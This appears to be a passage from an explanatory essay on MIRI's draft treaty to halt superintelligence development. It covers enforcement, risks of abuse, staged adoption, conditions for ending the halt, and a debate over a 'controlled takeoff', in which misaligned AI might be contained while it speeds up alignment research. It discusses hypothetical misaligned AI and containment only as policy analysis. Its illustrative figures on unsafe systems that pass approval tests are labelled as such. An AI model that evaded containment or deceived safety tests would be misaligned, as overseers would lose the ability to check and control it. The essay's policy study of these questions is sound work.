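The same critics expect developers to move to countries outside the pause or work in secret, and probably to care less about safety once they do. Scher and colleagues largely agree that a partial halt would fail. They think the United States could gain only about six months by stopping alone before a Chinese company caught up. Even if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the treaty bound everyone.

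That is why the draft treaty allows attacks on data centres. This reduces the risk of a secret project but adds a risk of war. A government that misread its intelligence could bomb a harmless site in a nuclear-armed country. The treaty would require an attacker to have credible evidence, act proportionately and explain publicly what would make it stop. But the council would review an attack only afterwards, and the two most powerful attackers could each block a finding against themselves.

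Governments might also abuse their new powers. Dean Ball's worry about the power of a single American licensing body applies even more strongly to a council of two governments that supervised most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian state. They reply that without a treaty, a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed perhaps one to ten people. That is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away would see the treaty as imposing surveillance now to protect against a distant danger.

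### Would governments sign it in time?

Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and foreign inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. They believed in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. The longer governments wait, the more chips will be in circulation and the more likely some state is to have built a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues also warned that the treaty could stop working if new methods depended less on large training runs, and pointed to models that already improve their answers by using more computation after training.

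MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes how governments could work towards it in stages. The United States and China could first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They could then open secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most important systems and give notice of major training runs. Later they would test inspection methods together and negotiate binding limits. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could make politicians act quickly.

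The events of 2026 lend that hope only limited support. The heads of several AI companies asked for slower AI development after the attack on Hugging Face, but no government has adopted anything close to MIRI's limits.

### Who decides when to start again?

The treaty would have no end date. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but none of the fifteen articles says what would justify lifting the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions:

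- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems.
- Experts have reached an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments can control misuse and keep dangerous systems from spreading.
- A globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously.

In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues also cite a public statement signed by tens of thousands of people. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

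The first two conditions would put officials back in the position that Soares worried about. They would have to decide whether a record of success with weaker systems carried over to a superintelligence, and which experts belonged to the consensus. The science might be much better by then, in which case Soares himself thinks officials could cope. If it had barely improved, they would have to extend the halt or guess.

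In online debates, some people who share many of MIRI's fears prefer a "controlled takeoff", in which an international body would let developers build more powerful systems, and use them to speed up alignment research, as long as people could still control them. They complain that MIRI's treaty has no real plan for ending the halt and would leave researchers to study older models without the help of smarter ones. One critic agrees that the halt might need to last for decades but doubts that it will. The critic thinks that if alignment turns out to be easier, it will matter a lot whether researchers have been able to work quickly.

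Defenders of the treaty answer that the council could relax the rules when somebody produced a credible safety case. They see no point in writing detailed conditions now, because officials will know more later. Researchers who needed more computing power could also ask for it. A critic replied that once the council starts approving more powerful systems, the treaty has become a controlled takeoff. One defender largely agreed, and saw little difference between the plans except in what to aim for once governments had some control over the race.

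The critic and sceptics of a controlled takeoff still disagree about what a safety case would have to show. The critic would accept evidence that people could contain a system even if it were misaligned. The sceptics think that any AI able to do the hardest alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust, and Scher and colleagues call a plan to rely on such AI "an irresponsible gamble". Officials could begin applying the critic's standard fairly soon, because they can already partly answer questions about containment, but the sceptics' standard would require them to wait until somebody could check a system's goals.

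Waiting is also risky because a treaty can collapse. One supporter of the controlled approach reports running war games in which this kind of agreement often broke down. If a halt had a 3% chance of failing each year, to use an invented figure, it would have a 14% chance of failing within five years and 46% within twenty. A longer halt gives researchers more time, but makes it more likely that a government or company will restart development before they have finished.

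Whether the halt is worth that risk depends on what people learn during it. In an earlier example, 90 of every 100 systems close to superintelligence were unsafe, and a test that caught 90% of them still left about half of the approved systems unsafe. If researchers used a halt to reduce the unsafe share to 20 in 100 and to build a test that caught 99% of unsafe systems without failing more of the safe ones, only about 0.3% of approved systems would be unsafe.

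A halt would therefore make the regulator's problem smaller while it lasted. Most officials would count chips and hours, and a smaller group would judge research, exceptions and what existing models were doing. The halt would postpone the decision about whether a superintelligence is safe, which MIRI trusts no regulator to make today. If the research produced neither safer systems nor a better test, officials who lifted the halt would still approve unsafe systems about half the time.
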